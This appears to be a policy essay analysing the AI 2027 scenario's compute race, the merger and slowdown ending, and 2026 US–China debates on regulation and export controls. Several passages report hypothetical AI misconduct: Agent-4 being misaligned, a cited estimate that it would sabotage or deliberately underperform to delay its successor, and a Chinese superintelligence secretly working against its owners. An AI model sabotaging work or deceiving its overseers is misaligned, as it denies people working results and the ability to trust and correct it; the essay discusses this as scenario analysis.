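Before the merger, OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent, which gives it 57% of DeepCent's speed. After the merger, it has five times as much, which raises that to 143%. The two-month lead keeps OpenBrain ahead during the first weeks of the slowdown, and the merger keeps it ahead for the rest. Without the merger, DeepCent would pull ahead until OpenBrain had a transparent model at least as capable as Agent-4, which OpenBrain would have to build with two-fifths of the compute it has after merging.

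The result depends on speed rising in proportion to compute. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, OpenBrain's fivefold compute advantage gives it 64% of DeepCent's speed, and the slowdown works only if Safer-2 arrives quickly. The cyberattacks also help, because when DeepCent's progress is 40% slower, a step that would have taken it three months takes five.

The merger is possible only because American companies hold their chips separately. DeepCent already has almost all of China's compute, so China has little left to merge. In the scenario, American officials draw up the plan in August, before anyone proposes a slowdown, to protect the lead if China threatens it. They expect a huge political and legal fight if the other companies resist, but the companies accept token payments and do not sue because their leaders get a place in the new project.

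Export controls also affect the outcome. Under the assumptions in the earlier compute table, one year of direct sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China would leave a merged American project with two to three times the compute of a pooled Chinese one, less than the 3.5 times OpenBrain needs.

### Objections to the slowdown ending

*Thoughts on AI 2027* is by one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risk of AI takeover, and does not speak for the whole institute. The author thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and is an exercise in hope. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree. They wrote the ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control after the same branching point, rather than what would most likely happen. They also think it very plausible that OpenBrain would never have caught Agent-4.

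With a longer lead, the slowdown would depend less on luck. If the US had a year to spare, the safety team wouldn't have to succeed in three months, and the President wouldn't need the cooperation of five rival companies. But a longer lead wouldn't help researchers notice that Agent-4 is misaligned. It also wouldn't stop China from attacking Taiwan, which China considers in December because it fears that America's compute will soon give the US an insurmountable lead.

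A stronger China would make the slowdown much harder. The MIRI author expects that by August 2027, after about six months of pooling its researchers and chips, China could be level with the American companies or ahead of them, with better algorithms despite a shortage of hardware. The American companies would still be in a close race with each other. The White House would then start to merge them because of reports that China was winning, and the extra chips would go towards catching up.

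The evidence from 2026 supports only part of this forecast. The top American companies were close together, but Chinese companies had not pooled their compute, and China would have to gain four to eight months in about a year for the forecast to come true.

*AI 2027 Response* raises the possibility that OpenBrain loses its lead even if it keeps racing. It gives a 58% chance, based on personal judgement, that Agent-4 would delay progress by three months or more through sabotage or deliberately poor work if it doubted that its successor would be aligned well enough. A delay of that length would use up a two-month lead. In that case, the committee would be deciding whether to slow down when it was going to lose the lead anyway.

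### How much there is to lose

The argument for racing also assumes that the side with a small lead wins everything. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In his reading, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's economies and defences stay about the same. He finds this inconsistent with a world that can cure cancer and upload minds by 2029. He accepts that many of his proposed defences look unrealistic today, but argues that they should be judged by the conditions in the scenario.

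Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reaches a similar conclusion about real policy. It argues that AI development has no finish line, that competitors can copy each advance, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. It also puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. Most measurements in 2026 show a longer gap, but the argument about the finish line doesn't depend on the gap being that short.

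If Buterin and the Asia Society are right, OpenBrain loses less by slowing down than the committee fears. The main difficulty with this view is that defences against a new weapon or hacking method take time to build and install, and in AI 2027 a two-month lag can correspond to years of ordinary research. *AI 2027 Response* accepts that a gap of a few months could make one AI system vastly more capable than another, especially in a fast takeoff, but adds that the weaker system might still be able to do catastrophic harm. That would be a reason for even a country with a large lead to avoid provoking the other side.

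### Whether a small lead favours a treaty

One side can pause alone only as long as its lead lasts. If both sides pause, the lag stops mattering, because neither can overtake the other while the agreement holds. When the lag is zero, a treaty is the only way to pause for safety work without falling behind.

The scenario doesn't support the claim that a small lead makes a treaty likely, because only the side that is behind wants one. In August 2027 China wants an arms-control agreement, but American diplomats don't respond because Washington would rather lengthen its lead. In the race ending, China is three months behind in November and offers unprecedented concessions, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he should stop when he is winning.

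In the slowdown ending, America and China are level in AI in December 2027. Their diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the governments choose none of these. Both have worked on ways to verify an agreement, but neither wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the other to comply. America also expects to pull ahead because it has five times as much compute. They reach a deal in July 2028, after superintelligent AI systems on both sides negotiate it.

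The summary of AI 2027 predicts that the race will end in war, a deal or what it calls effective surrender, because the leading country will gain a decisive military advantage unless the others get an agreement first. On that view, a larger lead gives the leading country more time for safety work but also gives its rival more reason to fight.

### A lead as time to spend

Many people in American AI policy want a lead partly because it would let developers be careful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in June 2025 that America must both win and deal with the technology's risks (Clark 2025). According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. His proposals included export controls on chips, safety research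 and transparency rules.

Staying ahead and developing AI carefully conflict when the lead is small, because care takes time. Export controls can reduce the conflict, since they slow the follower without requiring the leader to hurry. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had joined them. He concluded that the controls had become more important. Anthropic made the same case in its 2026 essay, which argued that America's main task is to avoid squandering its existing advantage.

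A lead gives time for safety only if the leader uses it for safety. In AI 2027, both endings follow from the same two-month lead. In the race ending, the lead grows to three months and OpenBrain becomes less willing to stop. A company would be more likely to use the time for safety if it committed in advance to pausing when it found certain warning signs. Anthropic had a pledge like this, but in February 2026 removed it for cases in which it lacked a significant lead.

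Being behind also makes China less careful. DeepCent learns about America's trouble with Agent-4 and suspects its own model has similar problems. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it picks a safety method that is supposed to reduce performance only slightly, and the method fails. By mid-2028 China has a superintelligent AI that is secretly working against it. America's lead gave it time to fix its own system, while making it harder for China to do the same.

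*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Amodei's view that fear of the Chinese Communist Party is a reason to help the American government be the first to gain the powers he expects from AI, such as drone swarms and total surveillance. The slowdown ending gives this objection some force, because a small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling superintelligence. Amodei would answer that democracies, unlike one-party states, can restrain such a committee, though in the story its members mostly restrain each other.

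A lead also helps only if governments can act before it runs out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A parliament that needs two years to pass a law gets little from a six-month lead unless the law is already in place when the warning signs appear.

### Kimi K3 and the case against regulation

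The size of the gap became an argument in Washington on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump who now co-chairs the president's science council, warned that America was in danger of losing the race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports his complaint that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a proposal that federal agencies approve models before release. He wanted what he called permissionless innovation, with targeted measures against specific risks.

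Anthropic had proposed nearly the opposite five weeks earlier. It wanted the government to have standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Axios presents Sacks's post as a possible reply to that plan and notes that American regulators can't control what a Chinese company releases.

Sacks was right about some areas, such as web programming, his main example. But on Epoch AI's broader index, K3 only brought the lag back to where DeepSeek's R1 had put it eighteen months earlier. That is weak evidence that regulation was causing America to lose its lead, and the approval rules that worried Sacks were still proposals.

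His argument is stronger for the future, but how strong depends on the kind of rule. Requiring approval before release delays customers' access but lets the company keep using the model in its own research. It therefore reduces revenue without shortening the internal lead, which is what matters in AI 2027.

Requiring companies to devote compute to safety shortens the internal lead slightly. By Scott Alexander's conversion of compute into months, a company that diverted 10% of its compute to safety would lose about two and a half to five weeks. A rule that stopped companies from using a dangerous model internally would shorten the lead far more. OpenBrain's slowdown is of this kind, and it immediately uses up a two-month lead.

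People who think the gap is small can therefore draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks takes it as a reason not to regulate, the Asia Society as a reason to doubt that America can keep a lead by denying China chips, and Anthropic as a reason to tighten chip controls. The measured lag doesn't settle which of them is right, but it counts against the claim that America had no time to spare in July 2026.

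### Amodei's call to pace development

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment.

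The leading American companies are so close together that if one slowed down alone, it would lose its place within weeks, probably to another American company. If they all slowed down together, they could do so for as long as America's lead over China lasted. A longer slowdown would need China to take part.

This also explains why Amodei could call for a slower pace four months after Anthropic urged Washington to protect America's lead. A country that wants to slow down needs either a lead or an agreement, and export controls help maintain the lead during negotiations. But the two policies can conflict, because Beijing has less reason to trust a proposal for a joint slowdown from a country that is also trying to cut off its chips, as the failed talks in AI 2027 suggest.

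President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the American government still announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

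An incident channel would help by letting Washington tell Beijing about a system like Agent-4 and present its evidence. But information alone might not be enough. In the scenario, DeepCent already knows about Agent-4 and keeps going because it is behind.
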